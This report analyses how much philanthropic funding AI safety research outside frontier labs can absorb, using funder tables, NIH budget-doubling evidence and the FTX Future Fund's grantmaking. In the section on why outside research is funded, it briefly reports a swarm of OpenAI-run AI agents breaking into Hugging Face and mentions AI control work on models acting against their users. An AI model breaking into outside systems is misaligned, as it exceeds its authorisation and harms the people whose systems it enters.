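# How much philanthropic money AI safety research outside the frontier labs can absorb

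## What absorptive capacity means, who pays for AI safety work and who does it

AI safety research studies how to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, whether people misuse a system or the system acts against its makers' intentions. Some of the work is technical, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, and some concerns law, policy and institutions. The frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, do part of this work. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Charities, universities, small companies and government institutes do the rest. A handful of rich donors pay for most of the work done outside the labs and government.

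Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, treat these donors and the organisations they support as a philanthropic sector separate from the AI ethics movement, which concentrates on bias, transparency and inequality. The sector began small. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and its early money came from a few private donors. As late as 2017, the Centre for Effective Altruism put total AI safety spending at about $9 million, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*.

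Far larger sums may soon be available. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Most of that would go to other causes, but a few per cent of it would exceed everything donors have so far spent on AI safety. Charities in other fields also worry about where the money could go. The Center for Global Development's *We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively* reports that people in the San Francisco Bay Area kept asking which organisations could absorb such amounts. *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?* (Hughes-Smith, 2026) calls this "the absorption problem".

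### The falling curve and the funding bar

Absorptive capacity is the amount a field can spend in a given period before the next dollar does less good than the funder's minimum standard, called the funding bar. In principle, a funder could find it by listing every grant that someone could make this year, estimating the good each would do per dollar, and sorting the grants from best to worst. Plotting the good done by the next dollar against the running total of dollars then gives a curve that never rises. Capacity is the point where the curve drops below the bar, or the largest *x* for which *v(x)* ≥ *b*, where *v(x)* is the good done by the *x*-th dollar and *b* is the bar.

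Suppose that in one year a field offers $10 million of grants that do 8 units of good per dollar, $30 million that do 5, $60 million that do 3 and $100 million that do 1.5. A funder who requires at least 2 units per dollar would spend $100 million, while one who requires only 1 would spend $200 million. The first funder's grants would average 4.1 units per dollar, but the next dollar would do only 1.5, so a donor who judged the next grant by that average would overrate it almost threefold.

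Global health offers a real example with an easily named unit of good, a child's life saved. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, found four that can save a child's life for about $5,000 in donations, according to Our World in Data's *Many of us can save a child's life*. In *The Economist* in August 2026, Alexander Berger, who runs the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argued that the marginal cost could rise to about $15,000 in the coming years. Funders buy the cheapest interventions first, such as malaria nets before malaria vaccines, and an influx of donations would exhaust the cheap ones. Berger thinks this is good news, since the more expensive interventions save additional lives. The rise would move the marginal million dollars along the curve from saving about 200 children to saving about 67. A funder that required at least 100 children saved per million dollars would stop once the cost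 passed $10,000 per child, while one that required only 60 would still be giving at $15,000.

The global health curve has a floor, set by direct cash transfers to poor people, which can absorb almost unlimited money. *MacKenzie Scott's USD26 billion in QALYs*, which compares Scott's giving with the most cost-effective health charities, notes that no amount of money could avert millions of child deaths as cheaply as bed nets do. Spending on that scale would push up the marginal cost until only cash transfers were left. AI safety has no accepted equivalent of the cash transfer and no accepted unit like a life saved. Its curve rests only on the judgement of grant assessors, and two competent assessors can draw it differently.

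The bar for grants depends on the funder as well as the field. Coefficient Giving committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. In describing that commitment, GiveWell mentioned the threshold Coefficient Giving applies to global health grants. It also mentioned that Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, has more assets than before and wants to spend them faster. A funder in that position has to accept less cost-effective grants or find better ones that nobody has yet proposed.

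The curve also shifts over time. Zvi Mowshowitz has served three times as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks outside evaluators to divide donors' money among applicants. His *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025) says that he struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, found plenty in 2024, and found even more in 2025, many of them outgrowing the fund's means. Earlier grants explain part of the change. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) says that when the field was tiny, the organisation mainly funded talent pipelines and early-stage research centres, which build future capacity. Organisations also need time to hire and plan, and Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives this as a reason to spend ahead of the expected wave of donations. A field that could use $500 million this year may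 therefore be able to use much more in three years, provided that someone pays for the growth in between.

How much money AI safety can absorb also depends on where the field's boundary lies. Only some definitions include protection against engineered viruses, academic work on trustworthy software, or work on how chatbots affect teenagers, and a wider definition includes more fundable projects. A claim that AI safety can absorb a billion dollars a year means little unless its author states the bar, the period and the boundary.

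### Pledges, commitments and disbursements

Reports about money for AI safety mix three quantities. A pledge is a stated intention to give. A commitment is a grant the funder has formally approved, often for several years. A disbursement is money the funder has paid out. If a donor announces in 2026 that she will give $90 million, then approves a three-year grant of $60 million in 2027 and pays it in equal instalments, the pledge is $90 million, the commitment is $60 million, and the disbursements are $20 million a year.

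| Year | Pledged | Committed | Disbursed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $90m | $0 | $0 |
| 2027 | $0 | $60m | $20m |
| 2028 | $0 | $0 | $20m |
| 2029 | $0 | $0 | $20m |

A journalist who counted pledges would report 2026 as the biggest year for funding, and the total would include $30 million that no organisation has been promised. Counting commitments instead would show a sharp rise in 2027 and a sharp fall in 2028, although the grantee's income was the same in both years.

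Real grants produce the same distortion. Coefficient Giving recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on the progress of AI. Counting the grant as a commitment puts the whole sum in one year, whereas equal annual payments would be just under $23 million each. The measures differ widely for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. By late September 2026 it had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes, approved grant agreements for more than $750 million and paid out nearly $200 million, according to Inside Philanthropy figures cited in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Its goal of $1 billion within a year refers to approved agreements.

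Some funders, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, add another stage by publishing recommendations that donors then carry out. The fund announced its main 2026 round on September 30, lowered the total by about $1.4 million within two weeks, and withdrew one recommendation after objecting to the grantee's public statements.

Money that has been paid out may still not have reached anyone who does AI safety work. The Observer reports that the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife Lori paid about $82 million in 2024, roughly two-thirds of its grants that year, to a provider of donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account that gives the donor an immediate tax deduction and pays charities later, and this provider's filings do not show where the Huangs' money ends up. With the largest sums under discussion, the losses come before any money is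 donated. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) models the new AI wealth as a funnel in which donors must first be able to sell their shares, then decide to give, then choose AI safety over other causes. Hughes-Smith would not "bet the farm" on forecasts of this giving, given the record of the Giving Pledge, under which billionaires promise to give away half their fortunes.

Commitments show how fast grantmakers, the people who find and assess grants, can approve them. Disbursements come closer to what organisations can spend, though a charity can still leave the money unspent after receiving it. Neither measure shows whether the spending met the bar.

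### Who works outside the labs

*A genealogy of AI safety* sorts about 115 organisations into researchers, funders, policy institutes, talent training, industry, community bodies and government. For example, METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous abilities. Redwood Research works on AI control, which means finding ways to use a model safely even if it is working against its users. The company Goodfire and university groups such as David Bau's in Boston study the inner workings of models. The Centre for the Governance of AI studies policy, MATS trains new researchers, and ControlAI campaigns. Britain, the United States and the European Union have set up their own AI safety offices.

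*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, from September 2025, gives the most detailed headcount, about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. These totals include about 110 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta and about 135 at government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. Subtracting both groups leaves around 860 people outside the labs and government.

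That number could be too high or too low. The list contains Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which is listed with 25 people, commented that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work bears on the risks of very advanced AI. Another commenter thought the undercount was larger than the overcount, because many academics work on safety without belonging to an AI safety organisation, and Chinese institutes are mostly missing. The figure is best read as a count of staff at organisations that identify with the field.

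The number of technical staff has grown by 21 per cent a year, according to the trend fitted in the same analysis. Philanthropic money has recently grown several times faster, which is the main reason to doubt that the field can use all of it.

### Who pays, and how much

Manifund, a platform for small public grants, keeps a list of the field's funders, including itself. The November 1, 2026 version relies on public information and best guesses.

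| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How it finds grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | mostly its own research, some open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | no route for applications |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | own research, on behalf of wealthy donors |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | mostly its own research |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | $100m | no unsolicited requests |
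| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | applications, part-time recommenders |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | applications, part-time evaluators |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | no open application |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | occasional calls, mainly to academics |
| Four smaller funders | about $7m | about $33m | open applications |

The columns total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving, which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna mainly fund, accounts for more than 70 per cent of the 2025 total and over half of the 2026 total. Its funding standard is therefore close to being the standard for the whole field, and a project it rejects has few other funders to ask for tens of millions of dollars. The other funders are less independent of it than they appear in the table. Jaan Tallinn,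 a co-founder of Skype, used to be the only donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main rounds, but Moskovitz joined him in 2026 and is funding $29 million of the $63 million recommended. Moskovitz also supports Lightcone Commons, a new fund on a similar model.

Two of the smaller funders have had a large influence relative to their budgets. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023 to fill urgent gaps. It has made more than 150 grants with about one full-time employee. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5–6 million a year through 2024, much of it to people early in their careers. It closed in August 2026, and the Transformative AI Fund took its place.

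The table excludes government funding. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled research fund of more than £27 million to which companies and charities also contribute. In the United States, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft bill of June 2026 that would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year, but considers it unlikely to pass. The table also excludes the labs' spending on their own safety teams and the computing power, valued at $250 million over five years, that Nvidia promised to British safety and security research in October 2026.

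Estimates of the total differ partly because sources count the same funder's grants differently. Coefficient Giving's public database shows $324 million for its main AI fund in 2025, but the organisation says it committed $351 million that year to technical safety, security and field-building. Manifund's figure of $409 million adds a second fund, for global catastrophic risks, to the $324 million. Some large grants are missing from the database. Smaller funders are harder to track. The Tactical Opportunities Fund's account on Manifund shows $1.75 million in grants for 2025, while the $15 million in the table is an outside estimate with few itemised grants to support it. Manifund also warns of double counting, since one funder often gives through another, but thinks the effect on the overall picture is small.

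In Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology and culture and a critic of the field, used the effective altruism movement's own grant data to estimate that it had spent half a billion dollars on AI existential risk since 2014. Fortune (2025) reported that by November 2025 her figure for a small circle of donors had passed $1 billion. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, used her research to argue that donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Whether or not he was right, her total is plausible, since half a billion up to 2023, plus Coefficient Giving's $168 million for 2024 and Manifund's total for 2025, comes to about $1.2 billion.

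The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, reports that a network around Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged $37.8 billion more, according to a New York Post article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. The $5.9 billion is close to the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has given to all causes since 2011, including global health and farm animals, so it must include a great deal besides AI safety. The $37.8 billion has only been pledged. Counting both sums as AI safety funding would make the field look more than twenty times as rich as it has actually been.

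Dividing Manifund's total for 2025 by the 860 people outside labs and government gives about $660,000 per person. This figure is useful only as a rough guide to scale, not as an estimate of anyone's budget, because the total includes multi-year grants and money for computing, and the headcount leaves out many academics. If the money tripled in a year while staff numbers grew by a fifth, the figure would rise to well over $1.5 million.

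### Why pay for work outside the labs at all

Funders most often cite independence as their reason for supporting safety research outside the labs. The Observer reports Tuna as saying that companies have strong incentives to make AI powerful and no comparable ones to ensure it is deployed safely. Berger told Smith that government moves too slowly to fill the gap and that, with companies, "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". He pointed to July 2026, when a swarm of AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a hub for software developers. OpenAI called in two outside organisations to analyse the breach. One was Redwood Research, which had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. Berger said Redwood would clearly not exist without philanthropy. He has an interest in saying so, but no other funder of Coefficient's size was available when Redwood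 started.

Outside groups can also work on methods that companies have little commercial reason to pursue. Some people in the field work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, and Coefficient Giving has put $10 million into an institute meant to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety. The public also needs information from groups that do not sell models. Epoch AI's statistics on AI progress, METR's tests and the AI Whistleblower Initiative are useful to legislators and journalists partly because no lab controls what these groups publish.

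The money's independence from the AI companies is disputed. The Astralis Foundation refuses gifts from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient Giving by default gives the shares it acquires in AI and biosecurity companies to a malaria charity, so that it has no stake in the policies it funds. But Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, observes that the next wave of donations depended on the labs' own share listings. Donors who hold AI shares also grow richer when the labs do well. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI too, so that a crash in the labs' value would hit nearly every large funder at once. Donors and labs also have older personal ties. Campos and Schiff recount that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, his institute's main donor, who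 became the company's first investor.

The case for leaving safety research to the labs is that their staff can study a model while it is still in training, run experiments on computing clusters that no charity owns, and change the product when they find a fault. The labs also pay far more. Campos and Schiff list below-market wages among the reasons charities in general find it hard to keep technical staff, and Berger concedes that government safety institutes have struggled to retain people. Coefficient Giving's behaviour supports part of this argument. It now encourages grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and for higher salaries to compete for talent, and it is looking for frontier lab staff who might leave to start organisations.

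These disadvantages affect absorptive capacity, and money can help with only some of them. Higher pay and rented computing power raise the cost of each project, so the field can spend more without necessarily doing more good per dollar. Donors cannot buy access to an unreleased model or a lab's internal records. Redwood got such access in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI invited it in.

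## When research budgets rise fast: the doubling of the US National Institutes of Health budget

The best-documented case of rapid funding growth in a research field is the doubling of the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US government agency and the world's largest funder of biomedical research. The NIH spent about $14 billion in 1998 and about $27 billion in 2003. A coalition in Congress had wanted to double the budget over ten years, but the Clinton administration chose to do it in five. *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) examined this episode when politicians were proposing a similar increase for the physical sciences. After inflation, NIH research funding grew by 76 per cent in five years, compared with 40 per cent in the previous decade. The budget then rose by only 3 per cent in 2004 and 2.2 per cent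 in 2005 and stayed flat for the next two years, so that by 2007 its purchasing power was 6.6 per cent lower than in 2004.

### More applications, then fewer grants

Scientists responded to the larger budget by applying for more grants. The main NIH grant, the R01, pays for one scientist's project and the junior researchers who work on it. Whether a young scientist gets to run a laboratory often depends on winning one. Freeman and Van Reenen count newcomers and previously funded scientists separately in their figures for R01s and equivalent grants.

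| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers: applications | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Newcomers: awards | 1,545 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| Newcomers: success rate | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Previously funded: applications | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Previously funded: awards | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
| Previously funded: success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

While the budget was growing, awards roughly kept pace with applications. After it stopped growing, applications continued to rise and awards fell. In 2006 the agency made 6,061 of these awards, fewer than the 6,327 it made in 1998, even though its budget was about twice as large.

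Bigger grants explain part of this. Between 1997 and 2003 the average award for a new project rose 59 per cent, from about $217,000 to $345,000. Total spending on new projects doubled, but the number of awards rose only 30 per cent, from 3,476 to 4,526. Some of the increase in award size was inflation, and some may have paid for extra staff.

Freeman and Van Reenen attribute the rise in applications after 2003 to scarcer awards, so the rise does not show that the field could use more money. In their model, each scientist wants one grant and can submit no proposals, one or two. When awards become scarce, good scientists who would have submitted one proposal submit two as insurance. By 2007 a new award took 2.1 submissions on average, up from 1.7 in 2003, and 28 per cent of successful newcomers had won with their original proposal, compared with 61 per cent in 1998. The extra proposals also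 took up the time of reviewers, who were mostly scientists with proposals of their own to write.

Making grants larger did not solve the problem either. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the non-medical research at American universities, raised its average award by 72 per cent between 1997 and 2006 while making only 13 per cent more awards. It hoped that scientists would spend less time writing proposals, but the number of proposals rose from 19,935 to 31,514 a year and the success rate fell from 30 to 21 per cent. In 2006 the agency could not afford to fund $2 billion of proposals that reviewers had rated highly, and that figure is a better guide to how much more money researchers could have absorbed.

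Young researchers suffered much of the harm from the slowdown. During the doubling, the number of postdocs, who hold doctorates and work on temporary contracts in someone else's laboratory, grew by 18 per cent in the biological sciences. Many of the additional postdocs came from abroad. The number of senior life-science faculty grew by 13 per cent. Neither group grew after the doubling. About three-quarters of postdocs in the 1970s went on to academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20 to 30 per cent of the larger 2000s group to do so. The average age at which scientists won their first R01 also rose, from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 in 2005. That trend began long before the doubling, but the NIH did not use the new money to reverse it.

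Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear evidence that the doubling produced more science. Biomedical publications from American laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999, and biology and medicine did not increase their share of the country's scientific articles even though their share of the basic research budget had grown. However, publication counts ignore quality, and nobody knows what would have happened without the extra funding. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that the same money spread over more years would probably have achieved more.

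### Why speed itself is expensive

Freeman and Van Reenen apply to scientists a model that economists use for investment in factories. The number of working scientists this year, *K*ₜ, equals the number newly trained, *I*ₜ, plus those who remain from last year. If a share δ leaves each year, then *K*ₜ = *I*ₜ + (1 − δ)*K*ₜ₋₁.

Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists, 5 per cent leave each year, and funders want 1,500. The field needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size. To reach 1,500 in a single year it needs 550, and the year after that it needs only 75. Recruitment falls without any budget cut, and training programmes built for 550 people have to shrink. If the field instead adds 100 scientists a year for five years, it never needs more than 170 recruits in a year.

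The model also assumes that disruption grows faster than the size of the change, so opening five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one. If disruption rises with the square of the change, adding 500 researchers at once causes 250,000 units of disruption, while adding 100 a year for five years causes 50,000 in total, a fifth as much. But with slower growth, the field gets 1,000 fewer researcher-years of work over those five years.

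Freeman and Van Reenen suggest that each grant include an extra payment into a reserve, which the university would use to keep researchers employed when budgets level off. They would also favour younger scientists over equally good older ones, because younger scientists have more years to use what they learn.

### How new money splits between pay and people

Most research spending goes on salaries, so a larger budget can be used to hire more researchers or to pay the existing ones more. The split depends on the elasticity of labour supply, *e*, which is the percentage by which the number of researchers rises when pay rises by 1 per cent. If *e* is constant, the number of researchers is proportional to *w*^*e*, where *w* is pay, and the wage bill is proportional to *w*^(1+*e*). Doubling the wage bill therefore multiplies pay by 2^(1/(1+*e*)) and the number of researchers by 2^(*e*/(1+*e*)).

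Take a field of 1,000 researchers who each earn $100,000, and let donors raise the wage bill from $100 million to $200 million.

| Elasticity *e* | Researchers | Pay each | Cost per additional researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $200,000 | no additional researchers |
| 0.5 | 1,260 | $159,000 | $385,000 |
| 1 | 1,414 | $141,000 | $241,000 |
| 2 | 1,587 | $126,000 | $170,000 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the number of researchers rises by 26 per cent and pay by 59 per cent. With an elasticity of 2, the number of researchers rises by 59 per cent and pay by 26 per cent. The last column is higher than the pay column because the 1,000 people already in the field get the raise too. A donor who budgets for new researchers at the current salary will therefore overestimate how many the money can add. Some of the raise may still be useful if it keeps good people from leaving or persuades students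 to enter the field. The supply of researchers also usually responds more over ten years than over one.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, looked for this effect across American research, using wage data from the Current Population Survey, a government survey of households. Scientists' pay rose significantly when federal research spending rose, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work depended on the defence budget. Postrel (1999), in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, reports that the data ran from 1968 to 1994 and that civil, mining, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such raise. This makes it less likely that a general boom in engineering pay explains the result.

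Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. At those rates, a programme estimated to have produced 150 units of extra research would really have produced 100 to 115. He also argued that government spending raised wages at firms that received none of it, so those firms could afford less research. Postrel writes that most of the money went into salaries, but Goolsbee says only "a significant fraction" in his summary.

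Later studies found smaller effects on wages. Thomson and Jensen (2013) studied subsidies for business research in 25 rich countries and found that research employment responded at least as strongly as earlier studies had found spending to respond. They saw no evidence that rising wages had seriously distorted those earlier estimates. Lokshin and Mohnen (2012), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, followed Dutch firms from 1997 to 2004. When the subsidised share of a researcher's wage rose by a tenth, pay rose by about 2 per cent. Both studies concern tax breaks for companies, which can often move existing engineers onto research, so they are weaker evidence about a sudden rise in grants to a specialised field. Together with Goolsbee's results, they make a zero elasticity implausible, but they do not show which of the other rows describes a particular field.

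Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, criticised American policymakers for subsidising the demand for scientists without considering whether the supply could respond. Persuading existing scientists to change topic increases a field's supply faster than training new ones, and Kyle Myers of Harvard Business School estimated what that costs.

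### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much funding would compensate scientists for a given change in research direction. It studies NIH requests for applications, in which the agency sets aside money for a narrow topic that it thinks scientists have neglected. To measure how close each request was to a scientist's past work, Myers used an algorithm that compared the request with the scientist's publications and gave more weight to rare topics that appeared in both. The estimate comes from scientists' decisions about whether to apply, since some passed up money for a distant topic while others applied for less money closer to their own work. The model also accounts for the number of competitors each scientist expected.

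Getting a scientist to move their next project one standard deviation further from their past work took a fourfold increase in expected funding. The 2018 version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small change in topic. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, for whom it is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

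Changing a scientist's work by 30 per cent costs about $4 million, according to *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers 2019), a summary for a general audience. The NIH typically set aside only $2–3 million for an entire request for applications, so the requests mainly attracted scientists already working close to the topic. According to *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association 2020), being in the top percentile of similarity to the topic had about 100 times as much effect on the decision to apply as being at the 80th percentile.

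Myers also compared winners with losers whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the requested topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. A funder who wants people to stay in a new field therefore has to keep paying them or give them another reason to stay. The published paper adds, in favour of targeted funding, that the scientists who pursue these grants may be productive enough to more than make up for the extra cost.

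### How far this carries over to AI safety

AI safety, like biomedicine, depends on one large funder and on specialists who take years to train. In both fields, the number of people able to supervise newcomers grows slowly. If grants rise suddenly and then level off, many newly trained researchers could end up competing for few permanent posts, as the postdocs did. Funding could also fall more steeply than the NIH's did if, as Chen suspects, the largest donors' fortunes all depend on AI companies.

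The fields differ most in size. About 20,000 scientists applied for R01-type grants in 2003, while AI safety has around 860 people outside the labs and government. The NIH was trying to expand most of a profession at once. AI safety could double by attracting a small fraction of the world's machine-learning researchers, so its labour supply may be far more elastic than that of science as a whole.

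Myers's results suggest that this pool is smaller than it looks, because researchers prefer to stay near their past work. At $4 million per scientist, the $570 million that Manifund counts for 2025 would shift the research of only about 140 established scientists by 30 per cent. That estimate is probably too low for machine learning. Machine-learning researchers can rent the same computers for a new topic, whereas single pieces of biomedical equipment often cost more than $100,000. Some safety topics, such as the inner workings of models, are also close to ordinary machine learning. A call for proposals on those topics will draw more applicants than one on agent foundations, but more of them would have done similar work without the grant.

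The NIH was also so large that its spending could affect pay across the whole market for biomedical researchers, whereas AI safety charities are small employers in a market where the frontier labs set pay. Some people will accept much less than a lab salary because they care about the work, but once those people have been hired, charities may have to offer the next recruits close to what the labs pay. At that salary, plenty of researchers could be available, since a few hundred more jobs would hardly affect the market. Pay would then have to rise steeply before levelling off, which a single elasticity would describe badly.

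Donors can also fund things other than researchers' pay, such as computing. Suppose a field spends $70 million on pay and $30 million on computing, and its budget triples to $300 million. If the proportions stay the same, an elasticity of 0.5 gives 44 per cent more researchers, each earning about twice as much. If half the new budget goes on computing, the field gets only 29 per cent more researchers, pay rises by 66 per cent, and each researcher has almost four times as much to spend on computing. Extra salary money partly goes to raising pay, but safety charities buy too little computing to raise its price. The extra computing money would still do little good if the researchers lacked experiments worth running at that scale.

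The case for growing slowly is weaker in AI safety than in medicine. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that research done a few years later is worth about as much, and their preference for young scientists depends on those scientists working for another 20 years or so. A donor who expects the most dangerous systems within five years might reasonably pay the higher cost of fast growth to get the 1,000 researcher-years that would be lost by growing slowly. That donor would still have reason to hold money back to pay the people the surge attracted once it ends.

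## Two sudden windfalls: the Future of Life Institute in 2021 and the FTX Future Fund in 2022

The NIH budget took five years to double, but in 2021 and 2022 two organisations that fund AI safety work gained access to hundreds of millions of dollars from cryptocurrency fortunes within months. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, received coins and could keep the proceeds from selling them. The FTX Future Fund was promised money by a billionaire and tried to spend it quickly.

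### A gift of joke coins

In August 2020 someone using the name Ryoshi created the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu. Ryoshi claimed to have given half of all the coins to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain (Fortune, 2021). Buterin had not asked for them, and in 2021, when they had become extremely valuable, he gave much of his holding away. Malwa (2026), in CoinDesk, puts the resulting philanthropy at roughly $1 billion. Reports usually value the Future of Life Institute's share at about $665 million, more than Manifund counts for all AI safety funders in 2025.

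People usually value such a gift by multiplying the number of coins by the market price on the day. This overstates what a charity can spend, because selling a large share of all the coins pushes the price down. Suppose a charity holds 100 million coins priced at $1 each, and every 10 million it sells lowers the price by 5 cents. If it sells in ten batches, the first brings in $10 million and the last $5.5 million, and the whole holding yields $77.5 million instead of $100 million. In a thinner market the loss would be much greater. Fortune questioned how much of the coins Buterin gave at the same time for Covid relief in India could be turned into oxygen and other supplies, and how soon. The $665 million is therefore a value on paper, and it would be a mistake to count it as money spent on AI safety in 2021.

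Because the institute owned the coins outright, it could take its time deciding how to spend the money, keep a reserve and go on paying people even if the donor lost interest. Nearly five years after the gift, Malwa still described the institute's money as one of the largest "AI policy war chests in the world".

The disadvantage for the donor is that the recipient can change direction. Buterin says he first backed the institute for its broad plan to reduce threats to humanity's survival. By March 2026, according to Malwa, he was complaining publicly that it had turned to aggressive political and cultural campaigning about AI. He fears that this approach could be authoritarian, fragile and counterproductive, and argues that strategies built mainly on regulation centralise power and are easy to evade. He still praises some of the institute's recent work, including a "pro-human AI" declaration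 with support across the political spectrum. A donor who favours strict regulation might think the institute has improved. An organisation can always absorb more money by widening what it does, but whether the extra spending meets the funding bar depends on which donor is judging it.

### A fund built to test fast spending

The FTX Future Fund opened at the end of February 2022. Its money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who said he intended to give away everything he earned. In *Announcing the Future Fund*, it set a target of at least $100 million in grants and investments that year and said it could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. Its team of four consisted of chief executive Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Will MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan. The Fund covered AI, biological risks, economic growth, relations between great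 powers and several other areas, with no specialist in charge of any of them.

One reader asked what the Fund would add, since Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) already seemed to have more money than projects. Beckstead replied that the two funders had very similar worldviews, but that he hoped new ways of giving would launch projects that would not otherwise exist. The Fund was thus a test of whether the shortage of fundable projects came partly from how funders looked for them. It particularly sought projects that could grow to productively spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

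The FTX Future Fund (2022) reported in June that it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million in about four months, and that it expected to commit another $25 million soon. Those sums are commitments, and the Fund had not paid all of them when its donor's company failed.

| | Regranting | Open call | Staff-led | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants and investments | 168 | 69 | 25 | 262 |
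| Amount | $31m | $27m | $73m | $132m |
| Average size | $185,000 | $390,000 | $2.9m | $500,000 |
| Number of $500,000 or more | 11 | 14 | 16 | 41 |
| Number for AI | 60 | 15 | 1 | 76 |
| Amount for AI | $11m | $5m | $5m | $20m |

(The amounts do not add up exactly because the Fund rounded them, and it also gives the open-call total as $26 million.)

The Fund had passed its minimum target for the year in four months, but mostly by conventional means. It gave 55 per cent of the money to 25 projects that its staff already knew about and chose themselves. The largest amounts included $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, about $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and $10 million invested in trials of a Covid vaccine. The Fund had expected the best of these projects to find money elsewhere anyway, and thought its experience supported this. So more than half of its rapid spending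 probably had little counterfactual impact.

Some of that money also went to Longview, an organization with ties to the Fund. Its website listed both Beckstead and MacAskill as advisers (Fortune, 2022). Longview is itself a grantmaker, so the Fund could record the $15 million it gave Longview as granted before anyone had chosen the projects it would pay for.

AI received only 15 per cent of the total, although it came first in the launch post's list of interests. The average AI grant was about $260,000, compared with $1 million for biological risks. This suggests AI safety had plenty of individuals and small teams to fund in early 2022, but few projects ready for large sums. The categories overlap somewhat, since the $34 million for effective altruism included groups that steer people into AI safety.

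### The open call

The Fund gave applicants three weeks, until March 21, and received more than 1,700 applications. Two people read each one, and at least two specialists also read most of those that the Fund went on to support. The Fund decided on a large majority within about two weeks and took longer over roughly 12 per cent. By comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund, which made smaller grants in the same field, took a median of 29 days to respond between January 2022 and April 2023, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues.

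The Fund gave money to only 4 per cent of applicants. Initial reviewers scored each application out of ten, and a fifth of the applications scored six or more. The Fund supported 18 per cent of that group, which accounted for about 61 of its 69 grants. A quick first reading therefore caught most of the eventual winners, though the same organisation made both judgements. The staff spent a lot of time debating borderline cases, and the whole process took about twice as long as they had hoped.

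A widely advertised call attracts many people with little interest in the subject, so the low acceptance rate does not show that good projects were scarce. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37 per cent of its applications in the period just mentioned. The Future Fund reported that most of its applicants had not focused on its goals, and that it accepted a much higher share of those who had.

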